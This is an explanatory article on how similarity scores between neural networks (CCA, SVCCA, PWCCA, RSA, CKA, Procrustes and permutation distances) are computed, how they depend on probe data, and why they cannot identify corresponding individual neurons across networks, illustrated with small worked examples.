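# Comparing individual neurons across neural networks, and how similarity measures depend on data

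## What a similarity score between two networks is computed from

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as an image or a stretch of text, into an output by passing numbers through successive layers of neurons. Each neuron multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the results and, in most designs, applies a simple fixed function to the sum. The result is the neuron's activation for that input. Training adjusts the weights, of which a large language model has billions, until the outputs are good enough. Nobody decides what any single neuron should respond to, so two networks that do equally well on a task can be quite different inside.

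Researchers compare networks to see, for example, how a network changes during training or what an update did to a model already in use. Much of this work reduces the comparison to a similarity score, a single number that often runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means "the same" by that score's standard. The number depends on several choices made in computing it.

### The activation matrix

To compare the internal activations of two networks, a researcher chooses a set of inputs, called probe inputs, and runs them through both networks. The activations of a layer with p neurons on n probe inputs form an n × p matrix, called the activation matrix. Each row holds the whole layer's activations for one input, and each column holds one neuron's activations across all the inputs.

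*Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) proposed centered kernel alignment (CKA), one of the most popular similarity scores. CKA is computed from two tables of activations, one for each layer, with a row for each input and a column for each neuron. The layers may differ in width, so one table can have 64 columns and the other 512. But both tables must use the same n inputs in the same order, so that row 7 in each comes from the same input.

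A made-up network is small enough to check by hand. Network A has a layer of two neurons, and four inputs give these activations:

| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Input 2 | −1 | 0 |
| Input 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Input 4 | 0 | −1 |

Neuron 1 responds to inputs 1 and 2 with opposite signs and gives zero for the other two. Neuron 2 does the same with inputs 3 and 4. Unlike many real networks, A does not cut off negative activations at zero, which keeps the arithmetic short. Many measures begin by subtracting each column's average, which is already zero for both columns of A.

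A column captures only a sample of a neuron's behavior. In *SVCCA*, Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017) point out that a complete description would be a lookup table with the neuron's output for every possible input. Nobody can build that table, and it would be hard to draw conclusions from it anyway. They instead use the neuron's responses to a finite set of inputs, taken from the training data or from a validation set (examples that developers hold back from training to check progress). Someone who ran only inputs 1 and 2 through network A would get only zeros in the second column and might conclude that neuron 2 does nothing.

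Comparing real language models involves more decisions. In *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction*, Potter, Eisape and colleagues (2026) compared 23 models in 276 pairs, including each model paired with itself. A language model produces activations for every token (a word or piece of a word), so they kept only those for the last token of each prompt, which gave them one row per prompt. They then computed CKA between every layer of one model and every layer of the other, and averaged all the scores into one number.

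As a result, a model does not score 1 against itself, because its early layers differ from its late ones. With Wikipedia text as the probe inputs, the highest reported score is 0.92, for phi-4 paired with itself, and the lowest is 0.106, for two sizes of Google's Gemma 3. The researchers also tried a summary that counts only each layer's best match in the other model. Under that rule, every model scores 1 against itself, and the Gemma pair's score rises to 0.288. The activations and the measure are the same in both cases, so a similarity score of 0.3 means little unless the reader knows how it was computed.

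### Outputs, layers and neurons

Two networks can be similar in their outputs, in how their layers organize inputs, or in what particular neurons do. People often confuse these kinds of similarity, but two networks can be similar in one way and not in another.

Outputs are the easiest to compare. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) calls similarity between outputs functional similarity. If two image classifiers both have an output for "dog", that output means the same thing in both, so one can count how often the classifiers agree. This often requires no access to the inside of either network.

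Hidden neurons have no such labels, so column 5 in one network's activation matrix has no particular relation to column 5 in another's. Many measures therefore avoid matching columns. *A Better Metric Will Not Save You* (2026) describes the usual approach, which machine learning took from cognitive neuroscience. Within each network, the researcher computes the distance between the activation rows for every pair of inputs, then compares the two networks' tables of distances.

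For network A, inputs 1 and 2 lie a distance of 2 apart, and so do inputs 3 and 4. Every other pair lies √2, or about 1.41, apart:

| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Input 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | 0 | 2 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| Input 2 | 2 | 0 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| Input 3 | 1.41 | 1.41 | 0 | 2 |
| Input 4 | 1.41 | 1.41 | 2 | 0 |

Another network that produced the same table would organize the four inputs the same way A does, whatever its individual activations were. The table's rows and columns represent inputs, not neurons.

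Sometimes we care about a particular neuron. *DORA* (Bykov, Deb and colleagues, 2022) mentions the Chinese-character watermarks on some pictures in ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. A classifier can come to rely on such a watermark instead of the object in the picture. Suppose an auditor finds a neuron that responds to watermarks and wants to know whether the next version of the model has one too. The auditor has to compare columns, looking for a neuron in the new version that rises and falls with the old one, input by input. A high score for the whole layer would not show that such a neuron exists. Neither would agreement between the two versions on ordinary test photographs, since few of those may carry a watermark.

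Klabunde and colleagues reason that if two networks give different outputs, their activations must differ at some layer, unless the final classification layer accounts for the whole difference. But two networks can reach the same outputs through dissimilar activations. They can also agree only because the inputs were easy, and then disagree on unfamiliar ones. A high similarity score between layers doesn't guarantee matching outputs either, because the score may ignore the kind of difference that matters for those networks.

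Two layers can also appear similar when their individual neurons appear different. Raghu and colleagues trained two small networks on the same toy problem, starting from different random weights. They plotted the most active neurons of each, and the curves looked nothing alike. Then they searched for weighted combinations of neurons that lined up across the two networks, and those curves were almost identical, apart from some flipped signs. This suggests that the two layers hold much the same information but spread it over their neurons differently. However, this is a toy example, and the most active neurons need not be the best-matching ones, so there could have been good one-to-one matches among the rest.

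Similarity measures can disagree even within one kind of comparison. Researchers typically report a single measure, according to *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (2025), although different measures often give conflicting results about which systems correspond.

### Where the inputs come from

Probe inputs can be the original training data, other real data, or inputs that someone generates for the purpose.

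The inputs are usually the training data or held-out data of the same kind. Raghu and colleagues explain that they care about how a neuron represents the features of a specific dataset, such as natural images, and have little interest in its response to random data. The weights were also fitted to the training data, so those inputs should exercise whatever the neurons learned to detect.

The mathematics doesn't require the inputs to come from the dataset the networks were trained on. Kornblith and colleagues worked mainly with CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, and ran some comparisons on the training pictures and others on the test pictures. They also compared networks trained on CIFAR-10 with networks trained on CIFAR-100, a similar set with a hundred classes. They ran this comparison once on each dataset's test pictures, so each time one group of networks was processing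 pictures from a dataset it had not trained on. The scores were still well defined and informative, showing that the early layers of the two groups were similar and the later ones were not.

Potter and colleagues went further from the training data, using four public datasets as probe inputs: text from Wikipedia, two sets of mathematics problems, and a set of questions that tests truthfulness. Each set contributed between 817 and 1,319 prompts. The 23 models they compared are open-weight, meaning anyone can download the weights, and range from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. Some of the probe text may well have been in the training data of some of the models, but the method did not require knowing whether it was.

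Instead of collecting pictures, a researcher can generate them through activation maximization, which starts from noise and repeatedly adjusts it until a chosen neuron responds as strongly as possible. Bykov and colleagues use these synthetic pictures to compare neurons within a layer without a dataset. Such pictures may not show what the neurons do on ordinary data.

Outsiders usually have to use something other than the training data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that none of sixteen notable open releases came with the data recipe that the standard definition of open source requires, though it mentions a Swiss public consortium that released its weights, data and training code together. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) lists training data among the subjects on which companies are most opaque. *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*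 (Orr, 2026) observes that copyright suits give developers a reason not to disclose their training data. The developer xAI has argued in court that a disclosure law would force it to give up trade secrets. Some of the data also comes from users, and a full release would breach their privacy. Some of it may no longer exist. *OpenAI Must Share Communications, Testify on Pirated Datasets* (Hershberger, 2025) reported that OpenAI deleted two datasets of pirated books that it had used to train ChatGPT.

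### Two limits

Bykov and colleagues describe two limits of existing similarity measures. The first is that researchers mostly use them to compare whole layers rather than individual components, and so often overlook the meaning of what the network has learned. The second is that the measures are "dependent on the availability of data". The following sections examine how far each limit holds today.

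"Predominantly" is accurate for the first limit, because ways of pairing single neurons existed well before 2022. Kornblith and colleagues cite work from 2015 that matched neurons across networks by how strongly their activations correlate. Such methods are still a minority. The survey by Klabunde and colleagues tabulates 36 measures, and only a handful pair individual neurons. The limit is therefore partly a matter of habit. It also comes partly from how the popular scores work, as the distance table for network A suggests, because once the activations have been converted into distances between inputs, the calculation no longer involves individual neurons.

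Any inputs that both networks accept will produce a similarity score, so an auditor who lacks the training data can still fill in two activation matrices and compare them. But the score depends on which inputs are used. *A Better Metric Will Not Save You* argues that what one compares matters more than how one compares it, and that researchers can mistake the effect of their chosen inputs for a fact about the systems. An auditor with substitute inputs has no direct way to check whether the training data would have given the same score. Comparing neurons instead of layers has the same problem, because the correlation between two neurons' activations also depends on the inputs.

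## Why layer-level scores cannot say which neurons correspond

Activation matrices from two separately trained networks almost never match entry by entry, so designers of layer-level measures have to choose which differences to ignore. Neuron order is an obvious choice because it is arbitrary. Researchers call a change that leaves a score the same an invariance of that score. The popular measures ignore much more than neuron order, so nobody can trace their scores back to particular neurons.

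Below, X and Y are the activation matrices of two layers on the same n inputs, after subtracting each column's average.

### Correlating combinations of neurons

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) is a classical statistical method that works with combinations of neurons. Give every neuron in X a weight and add up the weighted activations, which produces one number per input. Do the same for Y. CCA finds the weights w and v that make the two lists of numbers correlate as strongly as possible:

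ρ₁ = max corr(Xw, Yv)

The method then finds the most correlated pair of weighted combinations of neurons that are uncorrelated with every earlier pair, and repeats this until the narrower layer has no such combinations left. The usual score is the average of the pairs' correlations, ρ₁, ρ₂ and so on.

CCA allows any weights, so an invertible linear change to either layer leaves the score the same. Multiplying one neuron's activations by ten, or replacing neuron 1 with the sum of neurons 1 and 2, changes the weights but not the score. Raghu and colleagues consider this a good property because the next layer could compensate in the same way. If the activations X became XA, the next layer's weights W could become A⁻¹W, and their product would not change. Kornblith and colleagues object that training does depend on such changes. Even in a linear network, gradient descent (the standard training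 procedure) learns first along the directions in which its inputs vary most, so stretching some directions changes what the network learns. CCA also stops being informative when a layer has at least as many neurons as there are probe inputs.

Raghu and colleagues' variant, singular vector CCA (SVCCA), first removes noise by keeping only enough directions to account for 99% of each layer's variance, then applies CCA to those directions. Stretching a single neuron can now change the score, because it can change which directions are kept. Rotations, uniform scaling and shifts still have no effect.

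The SVCCA paper describes the lack of any preference for single neurons as an advantage if networks spread information over many neurons, and it gives some evidence that they do. In a layer of 512 neurons, keeping only the first 25 SVCCA directions preserved nearly all of the accuracy. Keeping the 100 neurons most important to the top 20 directions gave worse accuracy than keeping those 20 directions, which suggests that each direction involved at least five neurons on average.

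Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018), in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, noticed a problem with averaging. When they compared a layer during training with its final state, many of the canonical correlations were still changing well after the network's performance had leveled off. They took these to be noise, which a plain average counts as heavily as everything else. Their projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA) replaces the plain average with a weighted one, Σᵢ αᵢρᵢ, where

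αᵢ is proportional to Σⱼ |⟨hᵢ, xⱼ⟩|

Here hᵢ is the i-th combination found in X, and xⱼ is the activation column of neuron j. A combination gets more weight if it overlaps strongly with the layer's original activations.

PWCCA's formula includes single neurons, but only inside a sum. The survey by Klabunde and colleagues lists PWCCA as sensitive to neuron order, which looks like a mistake, since the sum is the same in any order. Rotating the first layer can change the weights PWCCA uses, so the measure isn't fully invariant to rotation, but this doesn't help identify matching neurons.

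Many questions about networks can be answered without matching individual neurons. Morcos and colleagues trained one group of networks on correctly labeled pictures and another on pictures with shuffled labels, which the networks could only memorize. In the later layers, the networks trained on correct labels were much more similar to each other than the memorizing networks were. The memorizing networks resembled each other no more than they resembled the networks trained on correct labels.

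### Comparing relations between inputs

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) is the distance-table method from neuroscience described in the previous section. *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* (Nili, Wingfield and colleagues, 2014) lists comparisons between individuals and even between species among RSA's uses, and in those cases too, neurons don't come matched. With n inputs, each layer's table contains n(n − 1)/2 distinct distances, or six for four inputs. To compare two layers, the researcher writes the distances from each table as a list and correlates the two lists.

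The transformations that RSA ignores depend on the distance measure. Rotation never changes the straight-line distance between two rows, but it can change their Pearson correlation, which the original version of RSA used.

Linear CKA, the standard version of centered kernel alignment, has a compact formula:

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

The bars denote the Frobenius norm, which is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. YᵀX has one row for each neuron of Y and one column for each neuron of X, and each entry is the dot product of their two activation columns. The calculation therefore compares every neuron of Y with every neuron of X, but it then squares the results and adds them up, and the sum doesn't show which pairs contributed.

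Kornblith and colleagues point out that the numerator can also be written in terms of inputs:

‖YᵀX‖² = tr(XXᵀYYᵀ)

where tr adds up the diagonal entries. XXᵀ is an n × n table with an entry for each pair of inputs, namely the dot product of their rows. The two norms in the denominator also equal ‖XXᵀ‖ and ‖YYᵀ‖. Linear CKA therefore depends on X only through XXᵀ. *Representational dissimilarity metric spaces for stochastic neural networks* (2022) explains that this is how CKA and RSA avoid depending on neuron order.

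Avoiding neuron order this way has a side effect. To rotate a layer, multiply X by a matrix Q for which QQᵀ is the identity matrix. (This definition includes reflections and reorderings as well as rotations in the everyday sense.) Then

(XQ)(XQ)ᵀ = XQQᵀXᵀ = XXᵀ

The table of inputs hasn't changed, so CKA can't change either.

### A rotated copy of network A

Take the two-neuron network A from the previous section and rotate its activations by 45 degrees to get network B. B's neuron 1 is 0.71 times the difference between A's two neurons, and B's neuron 2 is 0.71 times their sum (0.71 is 1/√2, rounded):

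| | B's neuron 1 | B's neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Input 2 | −0.71 | −0.71 |
| Input 3 | −0.71 | 0.71 |
| Input 4 | 0.71 | −0.71 |

For both networks, the matrix in the denominator has 2 in each diagonal entry and 0 elsewhere, so its norm is √8. The four entries of YᵀX are each 1.41 in absolute value, so their squares are each 2 and the numerator is 8. CKA is 8 / (√8 · √8), or exactly 1.

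The correlations between single neurons look quite different:

| | A's neuron 1 | A's neuron 2 | B's neuron 1 | B's neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's neuron 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| A's neuron 2 | 0 | 1 | −0.71 | 0.71 |

Comparing A with an exact copy of itself gives two correlations of 1 and two of 0, while comparing A with B gives four correlations of equal strength. The squared correlations add up to 2 in both cases, so CKA is the same. If A's neuron 1 were the watermark detector from the earlier example, an auditor searching for it in B would find two neurons that each share half of its variance, and would have no reason to choose one over the other.

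CCA and both of its variants also give a score of 1 here. So does RSA with straight-line distances, because B has the same distance table as the one shown for A. The Pearson version of RSA is undefined, because B's two neurons have the same activation for input 1 and a correlation needs values that vary. Two neurons is an extreme case, but it confirms that this version depends on rotation.

### Whether a score should ignore rotations

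Kornblith and colleagues chose this invariance deliberately. Any sensible score must ignore neuron order, and reordering is one kind of rotation in the broad sense used here. Rotations also preserve the distances between inputs. These distances seem meaningful, since networks that start from different random weights develop similar ones, and image techniques such as style transfer use them. Kornblith and colleagues also give an argument based on training. If the initial weights come from a distribution that is the same in every direction, as the usual bell-curve distribution is, then applying a fixed rotation to a layer's activations does not change the distribution of possible training runs, whereas applying an arbitrary linear change does.

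The arbitrary order of neurons justifies ignoring only reorderings, so ignoring other rotations has to be justified by the other arguments. *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (Godfrey, Brown and colleagues, 2022) shows why other rotations differ from reorderings in most real networks. They differ because each neuron applies a fixed, usually nonlinear function to its own sum. A common choice is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The paper works out which linear changes before such a function are equivalent to a linear change after it. For ReLU, the only such changes are reordering the neurons and multiplying them by positive numbers. If the layer had no nonlinear function, every invertible linear change would qualify.

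Applying ReLU to A and B makes the difference visible:

| | A after ReLU | B after ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | (1, 0) | (0.71, 0.71) |
| Input 2 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Input 3 | (0, 1) | (0, 0.71) |
| Input 4 | (0, 0) | (0.71, 0) |

Inputs 2 and 4 have identical activations in A, so no later layer can distinguish them, but their activations still differ in B. No linear map can turn B's activations into A's. It would have to send (0.71, 0) to (0, 0) and (0, 0.71) to (0, 1), so it would send their sum, (0.71, 0.71), to (0, 1). But A's activation for that input is (1, 0).

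Godfrey and colleagues also tested this on a small image classifier. They changed one layer's weights, either by a random rotation or by random reordering and rescaling. They then froze the network up to that point and trained the later layers for 50 more passes through the data. The networks recovered much better from reordering and rescaling than from rotation.

I think both sides are right about rotations, but at different points in the network. The next layer's weights can undo any rotation applied after the ReLU, so the rotated layer still carries the same information. A rotation applied before the ReLU usually changes what the network computes. There is good reason to ignore rotations when checking whether two layers hold the same information, but not when looking for a particular neuron.

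However, real networks differ by more than reordering. In another experiment, Godfrey and colleagues joined the early layers of one network to the later layers of another through a connecting step. When that step could apply any linear change, including mixing channels (groups of neurons that apply the same weights at different places in the picture), the combined network was nearly as accurate as the originals. When it could only match channels one to one, by reordering and rescaling them, accuracy fell more, but by less than 10 percentage points at all but one layer.

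Single neurons also aren't equally meaningful in every layer. Earlier work had found that neurons line up with human concepts, such as objects or textures, more often than random combinations of neurons do. Godfrey and colleagues reproduced this in ResNet-50, a widely used image network, where they found fewer concepts the further they rotated away from the original neurons. When they removed the nonlinear function (ReLU) from the output they were studying and retrained the network, rotation no longer changed the number of concepts. In ConvNeXt, which is designed without a nonlinear function at that point, rotation increased the number. So looking for a counterpart to a single neuron makes most sense where a nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately.

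### Procrustes distance, with rotations and without

Procrustes distance involves rotation explicitly. It rotates one layer to fit the other as closely as possible and measures what is left over:

d(X, Y) = min over Q of ‖X − YQ‖

The distance between A and B is 0, because rotating B back by 45 degrees gives A. *Soft Matching Distance* (2023) describes Procrustes distance and CKA as ignoring rotations, reflections, shifts and uniform scaling, but Procrustes distance ignores scale only if the researcher first rescales both layers to the same overall size.

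Procrustes distance behaves like an ordinary distance, so if two networks are both close to a third, they can't be very far from each other. Williams, Kunz and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations*, note that the standard scores based on CCA, RSA and CKA can violate this rule, which can mislead anyone using them to group networks. Procrustes distance is also related to decoding, or what other systems could read out of a layer. *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (2024) proves that, after suitable normalization, the distance sets upper and lower limits on how much decoding from two layers differs on average.

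None of this identifies neurons, but a small change to the formula does. Williams and colleagues define a family of distances that differ in which alignments they allow. The strictest member allows only permutations, that is, reorderings of the neurons:

d_P(X, Y) = min over permutations Π of ‖X − YΠ‖

Finding the best permutation is an assignment problem, like giving n workers one job each at the lowest total cost. A known algorithm solves it in time proportional to n³. The best permutation pairs each neuron in one network with a neuron in the other.

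For A and a reordered copy of A, this distance is 0, and the permutation pairs the neurons correctly. For A and B, the squared distance is 8 minus twice the sum of the dot products of the paired columns. Pairing neuron 1 with neuron 1 and neuron 2 with neuron 2 gives a distance of 1.53. The other pairing gives 2.83, which is also the distance between two layers of this size with uncorrelated neurons.

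One pairing wins only because the correlation between A's neuron 2 and B's neuron 1 is negative (−0.71), and this distance penalizes negative correlations. If the sign of B's neuron 1 were flipped, the other pairing would win with the same distance, 1.53. The calculation always returns a best pairing, even if no pairing is good, so anyone who uses one should also check how well the paired neurons fit. The formula also requires layers of equal width, a restriction that soft matching removes.

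In trained networks, the choice of allowed alignments noticeably changes the score. Godfrey and colleagues compared 32 pairs of small image classifiers with two Procrustes-style scores, where 1 means identical up to the allowed changes. At an early layer, the average was 0.77 when rotations were allowed and 0.62 when only reordering and rescaling were. At a deeper layer, the averages were 0.51 and 0.44.

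### How far the measures disagree

Kornblith and colleagues proposed a simple test of similarity measures. They trained ten image networks with the same design from different random starting weights. For each layer of one network, they checked whether the highest-scoring layer in another was the one at the same depth. CKA got this right almost every time, and the CCA methods rarely did. The same paper introduced both the test and the use of CKA for comparing networks. But on transformers, the design behind modern language models, all the measures did reasonably well.

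*Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* instead judges a similarity measure by whether it gives higher scores to pairs of models from the same family than to pairs from different families. The paper compares 35 image models, all trained on the same pictures, and groups them into families by architecture and training method. It reports the gap as d′, the difference between the two average scores divided by the typical spread of the scores.

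| Measure | Finds the layer at the same depth | Separates model families (d′) |
|---|---|---|
| CCA (average) | 1.4% | – |
| SVCCA (average) | 9.9% | 1.02 |
| PWCCA | 11.1% | 1.55 |
| Linear regression | 45.4% | 2.09 |
| Procrustes | – | 2.96 |
| Soft matching | – | 3.59 |
| Linear CKA | 99.3% | 3.91 |
| RSA | – | 3.95 |

Linear regression here means predicting each neuron of one layer from a weighted combination of the other layer's neurons.

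Among the methods that align one layer with another, stricter ones separated the families better. Soft matching, which matches individual neurons, separated them almost as well as CKA and RSA. Individual neurons evidently respond to different things in different families, and allowing rotation hides some of that difference. But a high d′ doesn't make a measure correct in general. If all the families had learned something in common, a measure that detected it would do badly on this test.

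The same authors then combined the measures using similarity network fusion, a technique from biology. Each measure yields a network of models, with strong links between similar ones. Repeated updates pull each network toward the average of the others, so links supported by several measures survive and isolated ones fade. The fused result reached a d′ of 12.42, about three times that of the best single measure, while averaging the scores did not achieve this. It also grouped self-supervised models (those trained without human labels) together across different architectures. However, the fused table has one row per model, so it improves the comparison of models without showing which neurons correspond.

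*ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024), the widest comparison so far, applies 24 similarity measures to 14 architectures and seven datasets of graphs, text and images. Two of its six tests check whether models that differ more in accuracy or in their individual predictions also get lower similarity scores for their last hidden layers. Three more use groups of models that the researchers trained differently. Some learned from partly random labels, some could rely on a planted shortcut that gave away the answer, and some saw altered versions of the training data. A good measure should rate models from the same group as more similar than models from different groups. The last test checks whether layers that are further apart within a network get lower similarity scores.

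No measure did well throughout. Averaged over the tests, CKA ranked first for language models, eighth for image models and 11th for graph models. The best measure overall for image models was a little-used one that counts how many nearest neighbors each input shares between the two layers. The same measure could also give very different results on different networks. In the test on layer order, PWCCA had a correlation of 1.00 for BERT, a language model, but only 0.11 for ResNet18, an image model.

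Small technical choices also mattered. The benchmark includes two versions of Procrustes distance, identical except that one first scales both layers to the same size. In the random-label test on BERT, where 1 means perfect separation of the groups, the version with scaling scored 0.49 and the version without it scored 0.86.

Restricting Procrustes distance to permutations had no consistent effect. On one graph network, the permutation version was much better than the scaled rotation version at detecting random labels (0.90 against 0.43), but on ResNet18 it was worse at detecting shortcuts (0.72 against 1.00). All six tests concern whole models, and none of them checks whether a measure has paired the right neurons.

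## Why two networks' neurons have no ready-made pairing

Nothing in two trained networks records which neurons correspond. A distance that allows only reorderings does give a pairing, but computing it requires a search. Pairing is difficult partly because of exact symmetries, meaning that different sets of weights compute the same function. Training can also distribute the same computation across neurons differently from run to run, so a neuron in one network may have no good match in the other.

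### Neuron order

Take a tiny network with one input x, two ReLU neurons and one output. Neuron 1 has an incoming weight of 2 and an outgoing weight of 3. Neuron 2 has an incoming weight of −1 and an outgoing weight of 4. For x = 1, neuron 1 gives 2 and neuron 2 gives 0, so the output is 6. For x = −1, neuron 1 gives 0 and neuron 2 gives 1, so the output is 4. Every row of this table describes a network with exactly those outputs, and the four networks agree for every other x too:

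| | Incoming weights | Outgoing weights |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2, −1 | 3, 4 |
| Neurons swapped | −1, 2 | 4, 3 |
| Neuron 1 rescaled | 4, −1 | 1.5, 4 |
| Neuron 1 split in two | 2, 2, −1 | 1, 2, 4 |

Swapping neurons together with their connections changes nothing because the output only adds up their contributions. Bürgin, Herbst and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Structural Symmetries*, write a network with one hidden layer as

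f(x) = W₂ η(W₁x)

where W₁ holds the incoming weights, W₂ the outgoing ones, and η is the function that each neuron applies to its own sum. If P is a matrix that reorders the neurons, then

W₂Pᵀ η(PW₁x) = W₂PᵀP η(W₁x) = W₂ η(W₁x)

P can move outside η because η applies the same function to every neuron. PᵀP then cancels because it is the identity matrix, so the reordered network computes the same function as the original, a property called permutation symmetry. A layer of p neurons has p! equivalent orderings, which is about 3.6 million for ten neurons and a number with 1,167 digits for 512. Each hidden layer can be reordered independently, so the counts multiply across layers.

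Training does not favor any particular ordering of the neurons in a layer. Their starting weights are usually drawn at random from the same distribution, and gradient descent applies the same rule to all of them. Shuffling the neurons before training, with everything else kept the same, would produce the same trained network with its neurons shuffled. Whether a watermark detector ends up as neuron 5 or neuron 300 therefore depends on chance in the starting weights.

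Fine-tuned models are the main exception. Fine-tuning begins with the base model's weights, so neuron 5 starts as the base model's neuron 5, and pairing neurons by position is a sensible first guess. Shone and Dunlap (2026) pair neurons this way in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* to compare each neuron of a fine-tuned model with its base version.

### Scale and sign

A ReLU neuron can also be rescaled without changing the network's output. Doubling its incoming weights and its bias (a constant that many networks add to the sum) doubles its activation for every input, and halving its outgoing weights cancels the change. Any positive factor works, so a single neuron has infinitely many equivalent versions. Rescaling doesn't affect correlations between neurons' activations, but it does change the raw weights and a permutation distance computed on unnormalized activations.

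Negative factors fail for ReLU neurons, because ReLU cuts off negative sums. They do work for the gated neurons found in many recent language models. In the common SwiGLU design, a neuron computes two different weighted sums of the same inputs, g and u, and its activation is

SiLU(g) × u, where SiLU(g) = g · σ(g)

The function σ rises smoothly from 0 to 1, so SiLU(g) is close to 0 when g is very negative and close to g when g is large and positive. The sum g therefore acts as a gate, letting u through or blocking it. Reversing the sign of every weight in u reverses the sign of the neuron's activation, and reversing its outgoing weights as well restores the network's original function. Two networks that compute the same function can thus contain partner neurons with a correlation of −1. Finding these pairs requires searching by absolute correlation, because a search for the highest correlation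 would miss them.

Signs also matter when interpreting a single neuron. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that pushes the model toward the word "John", both when the answer is John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when it is the Gospel writer. Each neuron contributes its activation times a fixed list of outgoing weights, w. This neuron's gate opens only when its activation is negative, so it adds a positive multiple of −w. Anyone who interpreted w without checking the sign would get the neuron's effect backwards.

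### One job, several neurons

In the last row of the table, two neurons replace the original network's neuron 1, which had an outgoing weight of 3. They have the same incoming weight as neuron 1 and outgoing weights of 1 and 2, so together they do exactly what it did. Both are perfect counterparts of neuron 1, but a one-to-one pairing has to leave one of them out. Any such pairing between layers of unequal width leaves some neurons without a partner.

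A trained network can spread one concept across several neurons. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) traced how Llama 3.1 8B Instruct answers a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found 257 neurons with a large estimated effect on the answer, picked out 23 whose descriptions seemed especially meaningful, and sorted these into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". The group for the concept "capital" has six neurons in six different layers, including one specific to English, one multilingual and one tied to Washington, D.C. Another model could easily divide the same work among its neurons differently, or do it in other layers.

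A network's size also affects how it divides concepts among its neurons. Cammarata's October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* describes training versions of an image network across a 300-fold range of sizes. In a small version, one neuron responds to many kinds of car, while a larger version has several neurons that each respond to a particular kind. If that is typical, the small network's car neuron corresponds to a group of neurons in the large network, and the single neuron that best matches it would agree with it only on some cars.

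### Where the architecture singles out no axes

Permuting neurons, rescaling them or flipping their signs leaves each one recognizable as a unit, but some parts of a transformer don't have natural units in this sense.

A transformer keeps a vector of numbers for each token, called the residual stream. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP block, which processes each token separately. Both read from the residual stream and add their results to it:

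new vector = old vector + attention output + MLP output

Inside the MLP block, one set of weights feeds a wide layer of neurons, each neuron applies a nonlinear function, and another set of weights turns the activations into the block's output. Because the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, it ties the computation to the neurons' axes. Researchers call these axes a privileged basis.

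The coordinates of the residual stream, by contrast, have no fixed meaning even within one model. If the whole stream is rotated, blocks that write to it can include the rotation in their outgoing weights, and blocks that read from it can undo the rotation in their incoming weights. Addition works the same way before and after. Many models also normalize the vector by dividing it by the root mean square of its entries, but rotation doesn't change that number, and any fixed scaling of individual coordinates can be folded into the next weights. The rotated model therefore computes the same function, so objections to similarity scores that rotation doesn't change are much weaker for the residual stream.

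Training can still favor axes that the architecture doesn't. *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (Brown, Vyas and Bansal, 2023) cites earlier work that found unusually large values concentrated on particular residual-stream coordinates.

An experiment by Arora and colleagues illustrates how much the choice of axes matters. They used sentence openings such as "The parents", after which a model should prefer "are" to "is". They ranked units by estimated effect on that preference, kept the top ones, replaced the rest with their average values and measured how much of the preference remained. Preserving the preference took about a hundred times fewer units when the units were the MLP's neurons than when they were coordinates of the MLP's output. The output is a weighted combination of the same neurons, so it contains no new information. They think the most likely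 reason for the difference is that the nonlinear function acts on the neurons and not on the output coordinates.

### Whether training repeats the same neurons

A nonlinear function ties a layer to particular axes, but two training runs might still produce different ones. Brown and colleagues tested both ideas on image networks.

To test whether the axes matter, researchers took a network with 92% accuracy on CIFAR-10, applied a random rotation to the first layer's sums before the nonlinear function, froze that layer and retrained everything after it. They then did the same to the second layer, and so on through the network. Retraining could not undo the rotations, and accuracy fell sharply. The rotated networks did about as badly as networks whose early layers kept random, untrained weights, so the rotation had destroyed most of the benefit of training the layers.

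The other test was whether separately trained networks end up with the same neurons in a different order. Infinitely wide networks would, because both would start with every possible neuron. Researchers had also seen signs of this at realistic widths. After one network's neurons are reordered to fit another's, averaging the two sets of weights can produce a network that works nearly as well as the originals. With very wide networks on CIFAR-10, averaging raised the error by less than 2%.

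Brown and colleagues measured the match directly by finding the reordering with the highest total covariance between paired neurons. As ResNet-20 networks widened from the standard width to 32 times that, averaging the weights worked better and better, but the match between neurons hardly changed. Wide networks also tolerated averaging without reordering, and they lost less accuracy than narrow ones even when averaged with a random network. The success of weight averaging in wide networks thus seems to come largely from their tolerance of noise, and it is weak evidence that the neurons correspond.

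Except at the narrowest widths, the neurons of two untrained networks matched better than those of two trained networks. This is some evidence against the idea that training leads every network to one natural set of neurons. But the measure averages over all layers, so a minority of neurons could match closely even if the average is mediocre.

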